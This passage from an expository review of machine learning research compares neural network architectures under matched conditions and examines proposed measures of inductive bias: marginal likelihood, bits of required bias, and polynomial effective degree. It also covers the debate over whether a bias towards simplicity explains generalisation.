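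In the same study, an ordinary transformer of the same size had a perplexity of 17.31, which is 1.25 worse than the three-group version with the same seed. This larger gap is harder to dismiss because the three-group version's standard deviation across seeds was about 0.1, although the baseline ran only once. The new design reached a given perplexity in 1.93 times fewer steps, but each step took 17% longer, so it was only 1.64 times faster in wall-clock time.

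When two networks differ in several ways at once, more seeds cannot show which difference caused a gap in their results. Jalili Torkamani, Hamid and Ishag (2026), in *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?*, trained two networks on FashionMNIST. The smaller had one hidden layer of 120 units and 95,410 weights, and the larger had three hidden layers of 500, 300 and 60 units and 561,470 weights. They trained each network once for every combination of two learning rates and two levels of weight penalty, without fixing the seed.

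| Learning rate | Weight penalty | Test accuracy, smaller | Test accuracy, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | None | 88.22% | 87.56% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 88.06% | 87.63% |
| 0.0005 | None | 87.68% | 88.77% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 88.52% | 87.90% |

Two ways of choosing settings that both seem fair rank the networks differently. When the networks use identical settings, the smaller one does better in three of four comparisons. When each uses the settings that did best on validation data, the larger one does better, with 88.77% accuracy against 88.52%. That difference is 25 of 10,000 test images, and changing the settings moved each network's accuracy by more than that.

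Jalili Torkamani and colleagues acknowledge that even if one network had clearly performed best, the comparison would not have shown whether depth, width or size was responsible. They suggest comparing networks of similar capacity in future. This would help, but it could not isolate depth completely, because adding layers either increases the number of weights or requires a narrower network. Testing a grid of depths and widths, with several seeds for each combination, would show how accuracy depends on both.

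### Enlarging the baselines

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, controlled for size more carefully. They built a network called CLIK that reads a document and generates an adapter, a set of small additional weight matrices for a language model. With the adapter in place, the model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. CLIK did better than two earlier generators, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, but it was also larger. Zhong and colleagues therefore enlarged both earlier generators to about a billion weights and trained a CLIK of half the size. All the generators used the same underlying language model, training data and number of training steps. F1, averaged here over six sets of questions, measures how closely the answers match the reference answers.

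| Generator | Weights (billions) | Training time (GPU-hours) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, original | 0.89 | 13,000 | 13.6 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, enlarged | 1.01 | 13,100 | 13.7 |
| SHINE, original | 0.48 | 13,600 | 21.2 |
| SHINE, enlarged | 1.00 | 23,700 | 25.3 |
| CLIK, half size | 0.51 | 23,500 | 23.7 |
| CLIK | 1.01 | 39,100 | 30.0 |

Enlarging SHINE to match CLIK's size reduced CLIK's lead from 8.8 points to 4.7, so size had accounted for almost half of the original gap. A half-size CLIK also beat the original SHINE. These results are much better evidence for CLIK's architecture than the original comparison, in which the models differed in size.

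Training time was still unequal, however. The half-size CLIK and the enlarged SHINE did take almost the same number of GPU-hours, and in that comparison SHINE scored higher, 25.3 to 23.7, although it had twice as many weights. Zhong and colleagues point to another version of CLIK, which generates only part of each adapter and needed just 10,300 GPU-hours. It averaged 26.4, more than any rival. But it beat the enlarged SHINE on only two of the six datasets, where its large leads outweighed small deficits on the other four. SHINE also kept its own training objective, so architecture alone may not explain the remaining gap.

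### Transformers tuned for one task

The studies so far compare a few existing designs. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm to adapt the transformer to one dataset, then tested the adapted design on others. This approach extends their earlier work on learning activation functions for image and tabular data. If a design adapted to one task also helps on another, the two tasks probably benefit from similar inductive biases.

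The two main kinds of layer in a transformer each depend on a non-linear function. The fully connected layers usually apply GeLU to each unit. The attention layers use softmax to turn the match between two tokens into a weight, which determines how much one token draws on the other. Teney and colleagues replaced one or both of these functions with the same kind of adjustable curve they had used in their earlier work.

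The method has two stages. In the first, the algorithm trains the weights on most of the data and adjusts the curves to reduce the loss on the rest, typically a fifth. For the algorithmic tasks, eight networks with different seeds share one set of curves. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the curves and train a new network from scratch, on the same dataset or a different one. The new network has the same size and training settings as the ordinary transformer it is compared with.

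They first tried eight algorithmic tasks:

- memorising which number goes with each pair of numbers
- deciding whether parentheses are balanced
- adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 97
- finding a marker in a sequence and returning the value after it
- adding four-digit numbers
- adding four-digit numbers with their digits in reverse order
- copying a sequence
- working out nested arithmetic expressions, again with remainders

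The adapted transformers learned these tasks faster, two to three times faster on ordinary addition and nested arithmetic, even though the researchers had set the baseline's learning rate as high as it could go without making training unstable. On some tasks, the ordinary transformer's results varied greatly between seeds, and the adapted designs removed most of that variation. On nested arithmetic, the ordinary transformer fitted the training data perfectly but made mistakes on the test set, while the adapted one solved the task. Some adapted designs also stayed accurate when the researchers made the networks narrower.

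For the copying task, the researchers tested the network on longer sequences than it had trained on. An ordinary transformer trained on up to 10 symbols failed completely. A known change to how it represents position helped somewhat, and learned curves improved accuracy further but didn't solve the problem. This comparison is less even than the others because the algorithm had adjusted the curves using sequences of up to 15 symbols. The test sequences, with 16 to 20 symbols, were still longer than any used to fit the weights or the curves.

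The gains seldom carried over to other algorithmic tasks. Most exceptions were between closely related tasks, such as the two versions of addition, and many designs did worse than an ordinary transformer on tasks they were not made for. Teney and colleagues measured accuracy after a fixed number of training steps because, on several tasks, every design eventually reaches perfect accuracy. A poor score can therefore mean slow learning rather than a failure to learn.

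Although the curves transferred poorly, a single design might still suit all eight tasks, because each curve was adjusted to do well on only one. In the researchers' earlier experiments with simpler networks, a single activation function learned on 22 algorithmic tasks together did much better than ReLU. They have not yet tried this with transformers, and they call it an open question whether specialising in one task has to hurt performance on others so much.

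Language and code gave very different results. The datasets included children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia, and programs in Java and Python. Adapted transformers usually did slightly better than ordinary ones. On the children's stories, they predicted the next token more accurately at 11 of 12 model sizes, but mostly by less than one percentage point, and the advantage shrank during training. The gains on code were somewhat larger relative to the total benefit of having a non-linear function. Nearly all the improvement came from adapting the fully connected layers, and replacing softmax in the attention layers rarely helped.

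Designs made for one language or code dataset generally worked about as well on the others. Teney and colleagues conclude that language and code require much more similar inductive biases than the algorithmic tasks do. That is plausible, but good transfer is less informative when the gains are small. If every design performs within a few per cent of the ordinary transformer, none can lower performance much on another dataset.

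In another test, the researchers learned a curve with a two-layer network, reused it in deeper networks, and trained each of these on web text with three seeds.

| Layers | Weights (millions) | Loss with GeLU | Loss with ReLU | Loss with learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 4.00 | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 105 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 133 | 3.72 | 3.78 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 148 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
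| 12 | 162 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

The learned curve performed at least as well as both standard functions at every depth. But the GeLU network's loss rose between eight and ten layers instead of falling as expected, so differences of a few hundredths may partly be noise. The 12-layer network with the learned curve also took almost three times as long to train as the one with ReLU. Replacing the curve with a polynomial approximation removed nearly all of the extra training time and gave a loss of 3.69.

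All these models are tiny by current standards. The networks for algorithmic tasks had two layers of 32 to 128 units, most of those for language had four layers or fewer, and the largest had 162 million weights. Teney and colleagues accept that the effects may vanish with more data. Still, the experiments show that the standard transformer is not the best available design for every task, even among close variants of the same size. The performance gap between it and the best variant ranges from very small on English text to very large on modular arithmetic.

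### Transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids

A larger change is to replace attention with recurrence. A recurrent layer reads a sequence in order and updates a fixed-size summary as it goes, whereas attention can look back at every earlier token. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) explains that, in theory, attention should be better at retrieving earlier text, for example to copy a name or match a bracket, and recurrence should be better at tracking something that changes. Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer. Because each kind suits different tokens, two models with similar average losses may be good at different things.

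*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a transformer, a purely recurrent network and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every transformer layer. The models had 60 million to 760 million weights and shared their training data, optimiser settings and method of choosing the batch size. For each architecture, the study fitted a standard curve for the loss with *N* weights and *D* training tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

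*E* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the other two terms shrink, and they were statistically indistinguishable between architectures. The hybrid had a meaningfully lower *B*, so it needed fewer tokens to reduce the last term to a given value. If β is 0.3, for example, a *B* that is 10% lower saves about 30% of the tokens. If the exponents are equal, this proportion is the same at every scale. Small differences between them are still possible, and would matter over a large enough range.

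Small components can change such rankings. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares Llama, a transformer, with three alternatives to ordinary attention, called GLA, Mamba2 and GDN, on five kinds of artificial task. The models had standardised sizes and identical training settings, and they saw the same data in the same order. Adding Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens, shifted the ranking drastically and increased the depth of reasoning that models could manage two- to fourfold. A ranking of "transformers" and "recurrent networks" may therefore depend on minor parts that one design includes and another leaves out. Teney and colleagues added Canon layers to the baseline for many of their experiments, because a weaker baseline would have exaggerated the gains.

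### Does architecture matter less at scale?

Some researchers think that architecture is a minor factor compared with scale and data. Teney and colleagues cite two studies for the view that architecture can matter less as models grow, including *Scaling MLPs* (2023), in which Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann trained large fully connected networks on images. These networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, but their accuracy improved greatly with more data and compute. The result shows that scale can make up for a missing inductive bias, though the bias is still useful because a network without it needs more data and compute.

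The other study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) by Tay and colleagues, supports this view less than the citation suggests. It compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one could change with scale. This is a reason to distrust rankings from small models, including those of Teney and colleagues, but it does not show that the choice of architecture is unimportant for large ones.

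In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. The training data and tokenizer largely determined this relationship, while even switching from a transformer to a recurrent design made little difference. This is good evidence that, among common language models, how well performance carries over to other text depends more on data than on architecture. But two architectures can follow the same relationship even if one reaches a low loss with half the compute, so the finding is compatible with the hybrid's advantage in *Olmo Hybrid*.

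Architecture can matter more as scale increases. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) compares networks trained to predict how atoms interact. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy. Equivariant architectures build in symmetries of this kind, while others have to learn them from examples. The equivariant networks improved faster as data, size and compute increased, so their lead widened. Among them, those with richer representations of geometry improved faster with scale.

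The contrast with language may come from the kind of knowledge the architecture supplies. The symmetry of a molecule is exact and holds for every example, so a network without it built in must use capacity and data to learn the same physics in each orientation. Recurrence and attention build in looser assumptions about text, and a large network of either kind can learn much of what the other has built in.

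## Can an architecture's inductive bias be expressed as a number?

A matched comparison can show which of two architectures has the lower test error on a task, but not how strongly each favoured suitable functions before training. Several researchers have tried to measure that preference directly.

### The chance of fitting the data at random

Suppose someone draws a network's weights at random and checks whether it labels every example in the training set *S* correctly. The probability that it does is the marginal likelihood, *P(S)*. It equals the total probability that the prior over functions gives to all the functions that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how well an architecture's inductive bias suits the data. With *m* training examples, it is related to the test error ε by

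$$P(S) \lesssim e^{-m\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon \lesssim \frac{\ln(1/P(S))}{m}$$

This is because a function with error ε matches *m* random examples with probability (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*m*ε). Functions with errors above ε therefore contribute, on average, no more than e^(−*m*ε) to *P(S)*. If *P(S)* is much larger than that, most of it must come from functions with lower errors, and a random network that fits the data probably computes one of them. The bound uses ≲ because it omits smaller terms, such as an allowance for an unlucky training set.

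With 64 examples and two possible labels, a *P(S)* of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, limits the error to about 20 × 0.693/64 = 0.22. An unbiased learner gives each of the 2⁶⁴ possible labellings the same probability, 2⁻⁶⁴, so its limit is 0.69, which is uninformative because guessing gives an error of 0.5.

The probabilities of all the labellings add up to 1, so at most 2²⁰ of them, or about one in 18 trillion, can have a probability of 2⁻²⁰ or more. *P(S)* therefore measures how well an architecture suits a particular dataset, and no architecture can have a high *P(S)* on most datasets.

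Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, tested a rigorous version of this bound on five image datasets, with training sets of various sizes, and 19 architectures ranging from simple fully connected networks to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The bound gave informative limits and predicted well how the error changed with the dataset, the architecture and the number of examples. For instance, it captured differences between max-pooling and average pooling. They also proved that if the error falls as a power of the number of examples, the bound is within a constant factor of the best possible for large training sets.

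The bound could not capture the effects of network width or the choice of optimiser. *P(S)* depends only on random weights, so it is the same whichever optimiser is used to train the network. The bound may help to explain why networks generalise at all, but it misses many of the differences that matter when choosing between two well-trained networks.

### Why a higher marginal likelihood can mean a worse network

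Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the model before any learning. People usually want to know how well the model generalises, which depends on how well it predicts after learning.

The difference is clearest if the examples arrive one at a time. *P(S)* is then the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct label after learning from the earlier examples. Suppose one architecture gives each of 64 correct labels a probability of about 0.805. Another gives each of the first 20 a probability of 0.5 and each of the other 44 a probability of 1. Both have a *P(S)* of 2⁻²⁰, so the bound limits both errors to 0.22. But by the end, the first is still wrong about 19.5% of the time, while the second is always right.

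Lotfi and colleagues found in a simple experiment that the marginal likelihood can be higher for the model that predicts new data worse. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model that allowed all nine with one that allowed only three. After about 50 points, the nine-frequency model predicted new points better. The log marginal likelihood was still higher for the three-frequency model, 53.8 to 28.9, because the nine-frequency model had predicted the first few points so badly. It took almost 300 points for the nine-frequency model to have the higher marginal likelihood.

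They also compared 25 convolutional networks of different depths and widths, including ResNets, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the prior strongly favoured small weights, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. When the prior allowed larger weights, the correlation became negative, even though the change hardly affected the networks' accuracy. Someone using the estimate to choose an architecture could therefore pick one of the least accurate because of how they set the prior.

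Part of this failure comes from the method of estimation. Nobody can calculate the marginal likelihood of a large network exactly, so Lotfi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which uses the loss around a single trained solution. It leaves out other good solutions and heavily penalises networks with many weights. Their likelihood also depended on the probabilities a network gives to each class, whereas *P(S)* as defined above depends only on whether the classifications are correct. Rescaling the weights of a simple ReLU network does not change its classifications, so *P(S)* should be less sensitive to the scale of the prior. The problem with the early examples affects both versions.

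Their partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, leaves out the early predictions. In the experiment with waves, they counted only predictions made after 85 points, and the nine-frequency model won by 28.9 to 11.5. For the image networks, the measure correlated positively with accuracy whether the prior favoured small or large weights, although the largest convolutional networks were overconfident and did not follow the trend. The conditional marginal likelihood is a better guide to test error, but it is computed by testing the model on examples it has not yet learned from. That makes it closer to a validation score than to a measure of the architecture's inductive bias before training.

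### Inductive bias in bits

Another approach builds on the measure of required inductive bias described earlier, the negative logarithm of the share of data-fitting functions that also generalise. In 2023, Boopathy and colleagues could calculate only upper bounds on this measure for real datasets, about 10¹⁶ bits for MNIST and 3 × 10³² for CIFAR-10.

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the bounds with estimates from samples. They first choose a hypothesis space, which is a collection of functions together with the probability of drawing each one. If *h* is a function drawn from this space after fitting it to the training data, the bias required for a test error of at most ε is

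$$I(\varepsilon) = -\log_2 \Pr\left[\text{test error of } h \le \varepsilon\right]$$

The researchers used two hypothesis spaces. One came from a Gaussian process, in which images that are closer together have more closely related outputs. They adjusted the process to the training data and drew 100,000 functions from it. The other consisted of fully connected ReLU networks with 512 units per layer. The researchers trained 100 of these networks, changing the starting weights and the order of the examples each time.

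Very few of the sampled functions may reach the target error, so counting those that do is not enough. The researchers instead fitted a smooth curve to the sampled errors and used it to estimate the probability of much lower ones. In the Gaussian process, prediction errors follow a normal distribution, so the total squared error follows a form of chi-squared distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables). The fitted curve is a version of this distribution with three adjustable numbers.

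| Task | Target error | Bits, kernel space | Bits, network space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1% | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The kernel space is the one based on the Gaussian process. In the Omniglot task, the network receives one handwritten character from each of five classes and must assign a sixth character to one of those classes.

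Boopathy and colleagues conclude that choosing a neural network at all provides far more inductive bias than choosing a particular architecture. On MNIST, the network space needs about 2,500 fewer bits than the kernel space. Plain networks help much less on Omniglot, presumably because their design includes no built-in comparison of the sixth image with the other five.

### How far the bits can be trusted

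These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. With 100 networks, the rarest result one could expect to see has a probability of about one in 100, or 6.6 bits. The MNIST estimate of 37.6 bits corresponds to one network in 200 billion, and the CIFAR-10 estimate to about one in 10⁹⁸. Even 100,000 samples from the kernel space can directly measure only up to about 17 bits. Estimates beyond that range depend on the chi-squared curve still being right there. The theoretical argument for that curve applies to the kernel space, and for trained networks the curve is only an assumption.

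A figure in bits is meaningless without its hypothesis space, because the choice of space matters as much as the task. CIFAR-10 appears nearly nine times as demanding as MNIST in the network space, but only 4% more demanding in the kernel space. In their 2023 bounds, Boopathy and colleagues calculated that ImageNet required 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits, and that it would require exactly as many if the correct output for every image were zero. With a hypothesis space designed for the all-zero task, the requirement would be 0 bits.

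The researchers also used the measure to score individual models. They looked up each model's published test error and calculated how many bits it takes to reach that error. The table shows some of the scores in the network space.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlexNet | 0 | 0 | 67.5 |
| DSN (convolutional) | 0.3 | 0 | 405.6 |
| DenseNet (convolutional) | not given | 7.2 | 507.1 |

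Ten of the 17 scores that Boopathy and colleagues report for these three datasets are zero. They explain that a zero means random members of the hypothesis space did better than the model. The scoring method is a more likely explanation than ordinary fully connected networks really outperforming AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The sampled networks have squared errors, but published results usually give accuracy, so the researchers treated 90% accuracy as a squared error of 0.1. A network that has learned nothing and outputs 0.1 for each of ten classes, whatever the image, has a squared error of 0.09 averaged over the ten outputs, which is better than the error assigned to a classifier with 90% accuracy.

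The researchers describe different models' scores on the same task as similar. That is fair for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where every score is below 8 bits, but not for SVHN, where scores range from 0 to 507 bits.

A small difference in error can produce a large difference in bits. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs, the mean test error was 5.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. If the errors were normally distributed, half of the runs would have an error of 5.58% or lower, so that target would require 1 bit. A target of 4.83% would require about 22 bits. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the 4.83% target would require only about 7 bits. The score therefore depends on how consistent the sampled networks are as well as how good the model is.

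For a given task and hypothesis space, the bits rank models in the same order as their published errors, apart from ties at zero, so they cannot correct for unfair conditions. The published errors came from separate papers, which did not match the models' size or training. The 2023 study had the same problem. Its CIFAR-10 result for ResNet-50 came from a paper about an improved training procedure, and one of its SVHN results came from a paper that introduced a new optimiser. The measure still attributes the whole result to the model.

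A fairer method would use each architecture in turn as the hypothesis space, matching size, data and tuning as far as possible. If one in four trained networks reached the target error with architecture *A*, and one in 64 with *B*, the task would require 2 bits with *A* and 6 with *B*. Researchers could count the networks that reached the target, as long as they chose one that some networks did reach.

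### Simplicity as the degree of a polynomial

Both of these measures depend on a probability distribution over functions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure the simplicity of one trained network instead. Like the total-variation measure described earlier, theirs follows the network's output along a straight path between two examples. It blends two images in gradually changing proportions and fits a polynomial to the outputs. The polynomial is a weighted sum of standard curves, called Chebyshev polynomials, of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. If $c_k$ is the weight of the curve of degree *k*, the effective degree is

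$$\text{ED} = \sum_k k\,|c_k|$$

averaged over many pairs of examples. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has an effective degree of 0.5. One that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 along a parabola has an effective degree of 1. Doubling the output doubles the result, so there is also a normalised version, which divides by the sum of the |$c_k$|.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and three seeds for each. Effective degree correlated with the generalisation gap at 0.94, more strongly than two versions of sharpness did. A small vision transformer showed a similar pattern. Among versions of CLIP (a model pretrained on images and captions) that other researchers had fine-tuned, effective degree still rose as the gap grew, while sharpness fell.

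They also followed a small transformer as it learned modular division, a task that produces grokking. Effective degree rose while the network memorised its training examples, peaked around the time it began to generalise, and then fell. The size of the weights only increased, so it could not be used to detect the change.

These results are promising, but each correlation is across networks with the same architecture, so they do not show that effective degree can predict whether a ResNet or a transformer will generalise better. The researchers also chose the best-performing version of each measure after seeing the results, although they did this for sharpness too. And 27 settings are few compared with the number in the earlier tests of generalisation measures, where measures that did well on average still failed in some settings.

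### Training networks to be simpler

Effective degree has a practical advantage over the other measures because gradient descent can reduce it during training. Zhang and colleagues added it to the loss as a penalty and compared the results with those of ordinary training.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 90.82% |
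| Larger vision transformer, ImageNet, original settings | 71.37% | 72.76% |
| Larger vision transformer, ImageNet, improved settings | 74.42% | 75.01% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16), ImageNet | 81.35% | 82.19% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16), average over five altered or harder image sets | 53.69% | 55.29% |
| BERT, one text-classification task (RTE) | 70.28% | 71.12% |

The penalty also helped game-playing networks on levels they had not seen in training. The gain for BERT is less certain than the gains for images because results varied by almost two percentage points between random seeds.

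This kind of experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes simplicity and measures the effect on accuracy. But the penalty requires extra computation. One version roughly doubles the work per step and reached 90.18% on CIFAR-10. The other reached 90.82% but processes about 13 additional batches of blended images for every ordinary one. For a comparison at equal compute, the ordinary network would have to train for longer or be larger.

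The benefit also depended on making the network simpler on inputs related to the task, not just in general. When the researchers measured the effective degree between images of random pixels instead of photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.31%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

The penalty did not prevent shortcut learning either. Zhang and colleagues tested it on collages that pair a digit with a photograph, like those of Shah and colleagues. With or without the penalty, the network's accuracy was nearly 100% but fell to about 48% when the digits no longer matched the labels. The digits were already the simpler feature, so rewarding simplicity did not push the network towards using the photographs.

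### Which measure for which comparison?

*P(S)* is useful for comparing architectures before training, such as checking whether one assigns more probability than another to the correct labels of a small dataset. It is poorly suited to comparing optimisers or widths, and a small difference in *P(S)* is a weak reason to prefer one architecture over another.

Measuring inductive bias in bits is better suited to comparing tasks. The comparison should use the same hypothesis space and target error for every task, but the published estimates used a stricter target error for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the tasks is more reliable than the number of bits.

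Effective degree is useful for comparing trained networks that have the same architecture but different training settings. It can also show whether the better of two architectures learns simpler functions, provided both networks are measured along the same paths between examples and their outputs are on the same scale.

Test error from a matched comparison is still better than any of these numbers for choosing an architecture for a particular task. It measures performance directly, without relying on a hypothesis space, an extrapolated curve or a definition of simplicity.

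## Does simplicity explain generalisation, or only assume something about the data?

One popular explanation of why networks generalise is that they tend to learn simple functions and that real tasks have simple target functions. Most of the experiments described so far concern which functions networks tend to learn. Critics accept much of that evidence, but argue that the claim about real tasks is an unproved assumption about the data, and that calling it "simplicity" makes it look like a general principle of good reasoning.

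### Labels that compress

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence for both claims. To test whether real tasks are simple, they measured how far labels compress. Suppose two people have the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one wants to send the other the labels. Sending the labels one by one takes about 166,000 bits. If both people have a classifier that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, it takes about 7,600 bits. The sender must transmit the classifier too, so this saves space only if the classifier compresses to less than about 20 kilobytes.

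Goldblum and colleagues used convolutional networks to compress the labels of image datasets, and fully connected networks to compress the labels of tables. Even counting the networks' weights and the decompression code, the labels took up much less space after compression for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tables. With uniformly random labels, the chance of saving even 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹. Real labels therefore differ greatly from the uniformly random ones in the no-free-lunch theorem.

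To test which solutions neural networks tend to learn, researchers turned tables into images, with one column per pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, so the architecture's assumptions about photographs did not help. The networks still predicted well, and an error bound based on their compressed size was close to their actual test error. An architecture designed for tables might do better, but the result shows that a network can generalise on data it was not designed for.

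They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which the short formula (2 + *i*) × *i* generates. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, so they generated ten-symbol sequences with untrained GPT-2 models. Repetitive sequences were exponentially more common than irregular ones. Repetition is a very limited kind of simplicity, so a preference for it does not imply a preference for short programs in general.

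Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity can work across many domains and sample sizes. For example, they averaged the outputs of a small convolutional network, which did better on CIFAR, and a large vision transformer, which did better on ImageNet. A penalty discouraged reliance on the transformer unless it improved the fit. The combination did well on small and large datasets.

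They also argue that an architecture can be chosen without expert judgement. If someone uses 20,000 validation examples to pick the best of 100 million models, the chosen model's test error will be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error with 99% probability. The finite-class formula gives a smaller figure, about 2.4 points. This holds for any data source, but it does not guarantee that any of the models is good.

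### A guarantee from file size

Wilson applies the compression bounds described earlier to a trained network by using the size of its compressed file as its description length. Lotfi and colleagues used compression this way to show that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

Wilson argues that a neural network's ability to fit random labels is not mysterious, because other models can do the same. A degree-150 polynomial with a stronger penalty on higher powers can fit pure noise perfectly and still give a reasonable curve on structured data. A Gaussian process fitted to CIFAR-10 with partly random labels reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues. Its marginal likelihood falls as the number of wrong labels rises, so unlike capacity, this measure distinguishes real labels from random ones.

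These results undermine the claim that only neural networks behave this way. They also show that a flexible model can avoid overfitting if it has a suitable inductive bias, but they do not explain why that bias suits so many real datasets.

### Simple classes and simple functions

In their philosophical analysis of the debate, Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the word "simple" has changed its meaning. In classical theory, a simple model class is one with low capacity, and uniform convergence links low capacity to a small generalisation gap. The newer explanations call a single function simple if it has a small norm, varies smoothly or has a short description. A class can be simple in the first sense even if none of its functions is simple in the second. For example, a class of ten extremely complicated functions has very low capacity, so the classical guarantee applies to it in full.

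According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the newer explanations identify a preference in the learning algorithm, label it a preference for simplicity, and then assume that this preference is good. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of single functions to generalisation, as the classical theorem does for classes of functions. Without one, they argue, these explanations rely on the word "simplicity" for the justification that a theorem used to provide.

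Wilson's bound looks like such a theorem, since it applies to one trained network and improves as the file gets smaller. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that compression bounds depend on a prior, and are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under that prior. Mingard and colleagues similarly say that a related bound is small when the learner's inductive bias "in some way aligns with the data". Wilson accepts that a badly chosen prior loosens the bound, though the bound still holds.

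Suppose we give about a million functions 20-bit names before seeing any data. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 300 training examples with probability 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. So the chance that any of the million functions has an error of 10% or more and still fits is at most about one in 50 million. If a function with a 20-bit name fits all 300 examples, it almost certainly has an error below 10%.

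This calculation does not require the million functions to be simple. If we assigned the names at random, the guarantee would still hold, but it would be useless, because the chance that any of the functions fitted 300 yes-or-no labels would be less than one in 10⁸⁴. The guarantee holds because few functions have short names. Whether any of them fits the data depends on how well the naming system suits the task.

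Wilson is therefore right that a particular network is guaranteed a low test error if its file is small and its training error is low, assuming only that the examples are drawn independently from one source. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are also right that this does not explain why training on photographs produces such a network.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved that some assumption is unavoidable. If the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, any formula that estimates test error from only the training set and the learned function is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more for many combinations of algorithm and data source. This is because the same training set and learned function can come from a target that the function matches everywhere, or from one that it matches only on the training examples.

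Formulas that also account for the training algorithm can do better, but if an algorithm can learn a suitable subset of parity functions, no formula can estimate its error to within 25 percentage points on every data source. Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and data. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which existing bounds their first theorem covers.

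The random-label experiments showed that any explanation of an interpolating model's small generalisation gap must assume something about the data, so it is unfair to criticise the simplicity account merely for that. The stronger criticism is that its supporters often do not specify which kind of simplicity they assume.

### One function in several languages

Parity shows how much the choice of simplicity measure matters. The table compares three functions of seven binary inputs on three measures. The third column counts the terms needed to write the function as an OR of ANDs, such as "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and not *d*)". The last column gives the average number of inputs that would change the output if flipped.

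| Function | Program | Terms in an OR of ANDs | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | `x[0]` | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | `sum(x) > 3` | 35 | 2.2 |
| Parity | `sum(x) % 2` | 64 | 7 |

Parity takes one line as a program, like the other two. Written as an OR of ANDs, it needs 64 terms, the most any function of seven inputs can need. A term that left out an input would cover two cases with opposite parities, so each term must mention all seven inputs and can cover only one of the 64 cases with an odd number of 1s. Parity also has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any input always changes the output.

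Program length is a poor predictor of which functions are hard for networks to learn. Parity has a short program, but in the experiments described earlier, networks with a strong bias towards simplicity did worse than chance on five-input parity with 16 training examples. The number of terms and the sensitivity both predict that parity will be hard, but their predictions differ for majority, which needs more than half as many terms as parity but has a sensitivity closer to that of the first digit. The transformers of Peters and colleagues did well on majority votes even when trained on noisy inputs, which suggests that sensitivity is the better measure.

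Sensitivity does not fully explain generalisation either. A typical random function of seven binary inputs has an average sensitivity of 3.5, half that of parity. Yet networks trained on 100 of the 128 possible input combinations did well on parity, while no learner can predict the remaining values of a random function better than chance. Low sensitivity may help networks generalise from few examples, but with enough examples a regular pattern can help them generalise even when sensitivity is high.

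How the inputs are encoded matters as much as the programming language. Suppose someone replaces each of the seven digits with the parity of all the digits up to and including it. This loses no information, but the parity of the original string is now just the last digit, a function with one term and a sensitivity of 1. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias.

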